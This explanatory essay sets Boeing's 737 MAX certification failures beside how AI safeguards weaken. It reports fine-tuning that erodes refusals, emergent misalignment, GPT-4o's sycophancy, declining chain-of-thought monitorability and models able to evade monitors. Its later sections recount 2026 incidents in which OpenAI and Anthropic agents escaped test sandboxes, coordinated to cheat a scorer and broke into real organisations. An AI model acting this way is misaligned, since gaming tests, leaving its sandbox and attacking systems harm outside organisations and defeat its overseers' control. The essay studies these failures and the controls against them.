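Delegation complicated the exchange of information. The FAA has too few staff to check every detail of a new aircraft, so US law lets it authorise manufacturers to do some of the work. Since 2009, Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, under which it selects employees to check compliance on the FAA's behalf. A government audit in 2011 found that such people had made about 90 per cent of the compliance decisions for one manufacturer's new design. The arrangement gives the FAA access to engineers who know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays those engineers and controls their careers.

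After the crashes, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, to review the approval. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), criticised both Boeing and the FAA. According to Insurance Journal (2019), it found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS. It also found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who held FAA authority. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel thought the FAA's limited involvement and knowledge had prevented it from properly assessing Boeing's certification plans for MCAS.

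### From one faulty sensor to two crashes

In November 2017, a repair company in Florida worked on a used angle-of-attack sensor and most likely miscalibrated it. Mechanics in Bali fitted it to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX on 28 October 2018 to fix an earlier fault. The replacement read about 21° too high. A correctly performed installation test should have revealed this, but the mechanic did not record the readings, and the photographs he later gave investigators showed a different aircraft.

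On the next flight, from Bali to Jakarta, the captain's column began to vibrate at take-off. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain gave control to the first officer, whose instruments were correct, and a third pilot riding in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain switched off the stabiliser motor about three minutes and 40 seconds after MCAS first activated, by which time it had activated 12 times. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew landed in Jakarta but did not tell the mechanics that the column had vibrated or that the captain had switched off the motor.

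A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. They faced the same warnings and did not know about MCAS. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, about as quickly as Boeing had assumed, but he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. MCAS activated more than 20 times over about six minutes, and the captain countered it for most of that period. He then passed control to the first officer, who trimmed too little each time. The force needed on the column reached 103 pounds (47 kg), above the regulatory limit of 75 pounds. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

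In early November, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual. The addition described what a false angle-of-attack reading could do and instructed pilots to turn off the stabiliser motor and leave it off. The aircraft kept flying with the same MCAS.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 suddenly showed an angle of 74.5°, about 59° higher than the right one. MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed it. After a second activation, the crew turned off the stabiliser motor, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down. They had to keep pulling on the column, and the preliminary report says they could not move the stabiliser by hand. The flight data suggest they turned the motor on again about half a minute before impact. They trimmed twice, briefly. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed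 with 157 people on board.

### Disagreement about the cause

Koenig and Krisher's *Safety board*, written for the Associated Press, reported Boeing's position that pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and use an existing procedure. Some evidence supports this. The crew from Bali saved their aircraft by turning off the motor, and the captain of flight 610 kept the aircraft under control for several minutes with regular, long trim inputs.

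KNKT also gives pilots and maintenance staff a share of the responsibility. It criticises the repair company's procedures, the sensor's installation, the incomplete report after the flight from Bali and the way the crew of flight 610 worked together. But it finds that MCAS was not fail-safe, that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong and that the FAA did not sufficiently oversee Boeing's delegated staff.

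The House of Representatives' transportation committee blamed Boeing and the FAA more directly. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the main factors the committee identified: production pressure from competition with the Airbus A320neo, faulty assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among delegated staff, and Boeing's influence over FAA oversight. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report. Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

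The investigators disagree more about whether Boeing hid information or failed to pass it on than about the sequence of events. The House report says that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. KNKT's account is more mixed. It records that Boeing openly proposed leaving MCAS out of the manual and briefed some FAA staff on the system's new limit. Those facts don't rule out concealment from others at the FAA, but they make secrecy less convincing as the whole explanation. They also show how a regulator can approve a change without the right specialists assessing it.

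Boeing's argument about the pilots is a weaker defence of the design. The company had justified the major rating by assuming that an ordinary crew would respond correctly within seconds. The crew that survived needed nearly four minutes and had an extra pilot to help. Even if the other two crews made mistakes, those mistakes were evidence that the assumption was unreliable. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a "gap" between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what these crews experienced, but stressed that the board did not analyse the pilots' actions in its recommendations.

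### Changes to certification and delegation

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked for safety assessments of the MAX and other airliners to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and for tested methods of predicting how pilots would react. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already reported in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

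Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide after the second crash. The FAA's review (2022) identified safety issues including MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands after each reset and its authority over the stabiliser. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. Pilots can always overcome it with the control column alone.

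Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can control an airliner without a pilot's command. When they make a significant change to an existing design, they must assess its effects on the whole aircraft using realistic pilot response times, and update the assessment if they make another. This addresses what went wrong in 2016, although someone still has to recognise that a change is significant. The Act also gives the FAA a say in which Boeing employees may act on the agency's behalf, and restricts it from delegating the review of critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour.

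Congress kept the system of delegation, and in 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. Separately, the FAA had taken back from Boeing the task of inspecting each finished aircraft and issuing its airworthiness certificate, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks with the FAA. These inspections check whether Boeing has built an aircraft to its approved design. They would not have caught the problem with MCAS, because the Lion Air and Ethiopian aircraft left the factory with the software that the FAA had approved.

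## AI models whose safeguards weaken with later training and long use

Boeing made MCAS stronger but kept an old assumption about how pilots would respond. AI developers change their products much more often, and each change can alter the safeguards themselves. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly calculating which word or part of a word is likely to come next. The calculation depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which developers set by training the model, first on vast amounts of text and then on examples that teach it to answer questions helpfully and refuse dangerous requests.

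"The model must not help anyone build a weapon" is a safety requirement, like the half-full rule for the tank. A valve enforces the tank's limit, and an engineer can replace the pump without touching the valve. But a model's refusals depend on the same parameters as its ability to write a poem or check a spreadsheet. Companies can add separate filters around the model, but they can't retrain its other abilities and be sure that its refusals will stay the same.

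### What fine-tuning preserves

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a new purpose or behaviour. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a model on its own letters so that it writes in the firm's style. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe the usual procedure as finding the change in the parameters, Δθ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

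Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the existing parameters. Each training example i has standing instructions sᵢ, a user's message uᵢ and a desired answer aᵢ, and p is the probability that the model gives that answer. An example adds 0.69 to the sum when p is 0.5, and 0.11 if training raises p to 0.9.

If a model is fine-tuned only on legal letters, the training objective doesn't reward it for refusing to help with a weapon. Two changes to the model that make the letters equally likely score the same, even if one preserves the refusals and the other destroys them. Fine-tuning may still leave most refusals intact, but someone has to test whether it has.

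Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might refuse harmful requests less often after further training. New training can overwrite what the model learned earlier, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on examples in which the model always does what the user asks may also make it less likely to refuse, because helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict.

### Harmless training data, weaker refusals

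To measure the effect, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of ordinary requests and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2, before and after |
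|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (text) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (text) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (pictures and text) | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each collection came with different standing instructions. Those instructions stayed the same before and after fine-tuning, so they can't explain the increases. Fine-tuning consistently weakened refusals of requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals, so a test covering only a few subjects could miss much of the damage. Training on deliberately harmful examples did far more damage, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to about 90 per cent.

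Mixing examples of proper refusals into the training data helped only partly. With 250 such examples in the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was 21.8 per cent, compared with 31.8 per cent without them. The rate was 19.7 per cent with 500 examples and 22.1 per cent with 1,000, still four times the original rate. Qi and colleagues had expected an incomplete repair because OpenAI had originally trained the refusals with a more elaborate method based on human feedback.

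These models date from 2023, so the percentages don't measure how much a current model would lose. But customers still need to know that a supplier's safety tests cover only the model as it was before fine-tuning. A school that fine-tunes a model as a tutor and relies on those tests makes a mistake similar to that of the Ariane 5 engineers, who considered a unit qualified because it had worked on a different rocket.

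### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security weakness. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two other sets of examples, which are described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure code, but requested by users for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class. Neither set produced the broad misbehaviour in the original tests. Betley and colleagues therefore suspected that insecure code caused this misbehaviour only when malice was the most natural explanation for writing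 it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other topics. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong advice. Rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers had a similar effect, even though the rewards gave it much less information than written examples would have.

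Wang and colleagues then looked for a cause inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, and found one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They propose that training can make bad car advice more likely by strengthening a pattern that also affects answers on many other subjects.

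Later studies reproduced the effect in other models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They gave misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of prompts outside their training subjects, with 1,344 answers from each model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour is broad but varies between questions. The activity inside a model before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions the misbehaviour will affect.

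Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the misbehaviour, and further bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

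Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misbehaviour in a model trained on insecure code. The two groups used different models and data, so Rao and colleagues' result doesn't refute this finding, but it is a good reason to check whether a repair depends on something as superficial as answer length.

Rao and colleagues also found no strong effect on a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to innocent questions, whereas Qi and colleagues measured answers to harmful ones. Answering each kind of question safely is a separate requirement, so a developer who tests only one can miss a failure of the other.

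It is less clear how often ordinary training causes emergent misalignment, because most of these experiments used deliberately bad examples written by AI models. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

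### Repairs that pass the usual tests

A developer who discovers bad examples in the training data might dilute them with good ones or train the model on good ones afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues tested both remedies and found that each could hide the misbehaviour from the usual tests without removing it.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. Four-fifths were safe, and the rest were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

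They got a similar result by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to no more than about 2 per cent of the standard questions. When instructed to format its answers like computer code, it gave misaligned answers to 43.3 per cent.

Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the code-like format, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned. That is about three of the 800 answers per model (100 to each of eight questions), compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

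A third remedy, inoculation prompting, pairs the bad training examples with an instruction that makes the bad behaviour appropriate. If the instruction asks for wrong answers, the model may learn to give wrong answers when asked, instead of becoming untrustworthy in general. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used this method in training. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction could become a trigger for the bad behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character. Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without an instruction. With the training instruction they nearly always did, and some did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

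The method worked better when a model trained on answers it had produced itself. In an experiment with wrong answers to trivia questions, such a model gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time when given the training instruction, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model had written the examples.

All three remedies reduced the misbehaviour, so a developer may still want to use them, but it is hard to know what to test afterwards. Few people would think to test a chatbot's safety by asking it about fishing trips unless they already knew about the poisonous recipes. Boeing's simulator tests had a similar weakness, since they left out the alarms that a real sensor fault would set off.

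### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of a trained safeguard failing in a product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

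OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model more sycophantic. During one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

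OpenAI had run four kinds of checks before the release:

- Automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of the model's personality, gave generally good results.
- Safety tests had the power to block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that it felt slightly off.

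None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models explicitly discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI put favourable numbers ahead of its testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

This was asynchronous evolution again, because OpenAI changed how it trained the model without adding a test for what the change might do. But OpenAI responded more quickly than NASA did in the shuttle cases. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A company that runs its model on its own computers can make that kind of repair while the system is in use, which NASA couldn't have done with a shuttle's seals in flight.

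OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when it cannot measure them precisely. It also concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch.

### Safeguards in long conversations

A safeguard can also weaken without further training. During a conversation, the model's parameters stay the same, but its input grows because it includes the earlier messages. Developers may have trained and tested the model mainly on short exchanges, so a conversation with hundreds of messages can fall outside the conditions they planned for.

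In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation continues. For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicide, but give an answer that violates those safeguards after many messages. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened or how long the conversations were.

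OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a related weakness in the company's models, which were worse at remembering instructions when they worked on their own for hours. Training the models to remember their instructions made them follow them for longer. OpenAI's existing tests had missed failures that appeared only when its staff used one of these models internally.

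Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the gradual build-up of risk over repeated interactions "safety drift". They argue that each answer can pass a test on its own while the conversation as a whole becomes dangerous, for example when someone splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. They add that a system with permanent memory may store a false or malicious statement and later treat it as fact.

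Experiments support parts of this account. Kasneci and Kasneci cite studies that found models become less safe over several turns of conversation. The smooth rise in risk over time is a conjecture. They draw it as a curve, which they say illustrates a hypothesis and does not estimate anything.

OpenAI has since reported progress in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which describes new training and short notes that carry safety information from one conversation to the next. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in cases involving suicide and self-harm, and by 16 per cent in cases involving harm to others. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If 40 per cent of responses had been safe before, for example, a 50 per cent improvement would bring that to 60 per cent. OpenAI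 also ran the tests itself, but the results suggest that developers can reduce the weakening of safeguards once they train and test for it.

### Do safeguards erode over many updates?

If one round of training can weaken a safeguard, many rounds might weaken it further. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) considers this possibility for systems that help to improve themselves. It defines "safety-property erosion" as the weakening of a previously reliable limit by successive updates, even as the system gets better at its tasks.

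In their description, such a system proposes changes to itself, an evaluator selects one, and the next version inherits it. Suppose an AI agent that writes software finds a way around a permission check. If it uses the trick only once, the problem ends there. But it might save the trick as a reusable skill and score highly for finishing the task, and developers might then train a new model on records of its work. An evaluator that scores only task completion would keep favouring the trick. Shortcuts persist in much the same way in Rasmussen's account of migration.

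Most of the experiments behind this idea cover only one or a few rounds of training. Gong and colleagues say it is an open question whether protections survive longer sequences of different updates. If each update preserved 99 per cent of a model's remaining correct refusals and nobody repaired the losses, about 61 per cent would remain after 50 updates. But an update could restore refusals that an earlier one had damaged, and developers can reject a version that fails a test.

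OpenAI's figures show some safeguards improving across successive versions of its products, which counts against the idea that updates weaken every safeguard in an AI model. OpenAI says GPT-5 gave over 25 per cent fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. Platformer reports that the company also claimed to have reduced responses that did not fully comply with its rules by 65 to 80 per cent compared with August 2025.

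The figures are weaker evidence about safeguards in general, because OpenAI chose what to measure and had worked on these behaviours after public criticism. We would expect a safeguard to improve when a company trains for it, tests it and has its reputation at stake. The figures don't show what happened to safeguards that received less attention, as those against sycophancy did before April 2025.

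### Less useful evidence from a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this text, called a chain of thought, or have another program search it for signs that the model is cheating or breaking a rule. The final answer alone may not show these signs. In the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues report that such monitoring has been effective at detecting misbehaviour, but warn that it may be fragile if developers change their training methods or data, or make models larger.

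In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that this feedback had become worse. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes the company's safety documentation, which describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability here means how far the written reasoning reveals the model's misbehaviour. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI tested monitorability in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where the company encouraged the model to evade monitoring.

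OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade the company's monitors in adversarial conditions. This finding came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them, so it is evidence of ability rather than tendency. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

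Astra may therefore behave better than its predecessor while giving its developers less warning when it does misbehave. The lower rate of violations is less reassuring if OpenAI counted them by reading the model's reasoning, because some of the apparent improvement could be violations it failed to notice. If it checked the model's actions directly, less revealing reasoning would not affect the count. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical essay on the release, argues that some of the results OpenAI presents as better alignment may be warning signs.

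The cause of the decline is uncertain. Astra uses a new internal design, the looped Transformer, which alarmed several safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026). They feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Such a standard could require developers to check that a model's reasoning is readable before they release it. At present, each company decides for itself how much readability to give up.

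## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

AI companies test whether a new model could help with a cyberattack by having it attempt one. The model works as an agent, using a computer and taking many steps without a person's help. Developers switch off some of its usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack anything reveals little about what it could do. They then depend heavily on another safety requirement, that the model must not affect anything outside the test. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic violated this requirement and broke into the systems of real organisations.

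### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its tests in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet and the company's other systems. Some agents needed extra software, so OpenAI let them install it through an internal service called Artifactory. The sandbox was therefore secure only if agents couldn't use Artifactory for anything else. OpenAI also meant the agents to work separately, but many shared a login for the service.

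The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which a model has to attack a piece of software. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of them and that some may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. From 8 July they reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. They then used exposed login details and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data.

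According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. The investigators concluded that the agents' main reason for the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it to help the others cheat.

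OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory during training | Around this time, an internal team saw agents using a message board and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory during a test | An alert led staff to the test and its message board, but they advised that it need not stop |
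| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working | Staff found the break-in, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Restarted the cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after an alert |

The agents had been on the internet for 11 days by the alert of 19 July, almost eight weeks after they first got out through Artifactory. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the agents first obtained Hugging Face's internal data. Hugging Face had already caught the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next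 day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI linked the agents to the intrusion when staff investigating the agents' attack on its own infrastructure found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

OpenAI was responsible for checking its own sandbox, but different people there held different parts of the evidence. The staff who responded to the June alert knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not. As at Buncefield, people close to the equipment saw a fault that the people in charge did not know about.

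OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so this part of the history relies on an account by OpenAI and the advisers it hired.

### Had the isolation ever worked?

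A requirement can erode only if people once upheld it. OpenAI's isolation may have been good enough until models became more capable, or it may never have worked as designed. People may also have stopped checking it under pressure of work.

OpenAI stresses the models' growing abilities. It says its controls reflected what it understood about the threat at the time, and the agents did escape through previously unknown flaws. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Improving a model in this way without strengthening its sandbox is an example of asynchronous evolution.

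It is less certain that the isolation had worked before. The first known case of an agent writing a file of its own to Artifactory dates from April 2026, but OpenAI learned about much of the early activity by searching old records after the break-in. Agents may have done similar things earlier without anyone looking. The agents were probably never separated from one another. They built their first message board with the login OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw, and METR understands that Artifactory does not separate its users' activity.

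The models' abilities do not fully explain what happened after 26 May, because OpenAI staff had by then seen agents using the internet without permission. The clearest lapse came on 27 June, when responders understood roughly what was happening and let the test continue. In July, responders rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the flaws they knew about, but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI gives no reason for letting the June test continue. The responders may have been busy, or they may have thought some cheating was normal in a hacking test, so there is too little evidence to blame their workload.

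Something closer to migration happened during training. OpenAI rewarded agents for finishing tasks, and some finished them by getting around the limits of their environment. For example, one agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one of the prototype's training runs went on, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between them rose sharply.

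The agents that set up the July message board had also trained during the weeks when the earlier board and internet access were available. By failing to close off the board and internet access in May, OpenAI may have contributed to the agents' behaviour in July.

### Anthropic's open sandboxes

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. In one, a model attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

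The tests should have had no internet access, and Anthropic told the models that they had none. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment it was using. Neither company knew this, though both could have checked the connection before the tests or read the records more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic had started a company-wide effort to strengthen its security that April, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Anthropic admits that this effort did not cover its tests, especially those run in other companies' environments.

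Anthropic acted quickly once it began its review on 23 July. It stopped its cyber tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, although it had trouble reaching one of them. But the earliest of these incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. In August, Anthropic came across transcripts that its search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident, from January, that had gone undetected for at least six months.

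The evidence suggests that the isolation in these four cases was never in place, and that nobody had relaxed a working barrier or waived a rule. If Irregular's sandboxes had once been closed, however, the isolation requirement would have eroded when somebody opened them.

Better models made the open connection more dangerous. Anthropic began testing its models' hacking skills in February 2025, and a weaker model might have run in the same sandbox without harming anyone. But the attacks mostly used basic, well-known methods, and the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so persistence probably mattered more than exceptional skill.

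Anthropic describes work pressure weakening the checks on its training, but not the checks on these tests. By spring 2026, it was creating training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped changing them for about a month and found problems in over 10 per cent of them. Human reviewers also wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while models without this training misbehaved less.

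The experiment makes the connection plausible, but it doesn't show that flawed environments caused these particular attacks. Anthropic later looked for the origin of the faulty reasoning in one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, but could not find a definite cause.

That later investigation also changed Anthropic's view of the models' part in the incidents. In July, the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken the real internet for a simulation. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. Its researchers replayed parts of the run in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package, with added clues that the surroundings were real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had also pointed out in July that its newest model stopped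 by itself when it realised its target was real, but in most replays that model continued.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident that did not involve a failure of isolation. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, but the testers had deliberately given it internet access. They depended on the model to stay within its task.

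### New rules for testing

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research prototype and of models derived from it. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reported on that pause and on new security rules. OpenAI said a significant number of training runs and tests of the then unreleased Astra would stay paused until they met the new standard.

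High-risk tests must now run behind two separate layers of network isolation. OpenAI is also extending its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning, which had covered only some of its work. It expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a serious warning and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. Before Challenger's launch, the burden was on those who wanted to delay, and OpenAI's responders on 27 June apparently also treated continuing as the default.

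OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but developers should be able to build a monitor that recognises an attack they have already studied. Detecting an unfamiliar kind of escape would be a harder test.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt new practices:

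- Before testing begins, they should verify that the sandbox is closed and have the model try to escape from it under close supervision.
- They should confirm that each task has a solution, because agents often look elsewhere when they cannot complete a task.
- They should tell the model which systems it may attack and give it instructions such as "You should not access the internet". The old wording, that it had no access, was a claim that could be false.
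- They should monitor each run as it happens and end it if the model goes beyond its task.

These practices directly address what went wrong, and they make it clear that someone has to check the connection. They will be easy to neglect, because if the isolation is good, nearly every check will find nothing wrong. The checks are still worth making, because when Anthropic reviewed its own sandboxes, it found several configuration errors that models had used, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

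The models themselves remain an imperfect safeguard. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

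### Relying on AI to check AI

The investigators relied on AI because they had far more material than people could read. For its wider search, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need more than 380 years of full-time work to review them. METR also had to hand much of its analysis to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents".

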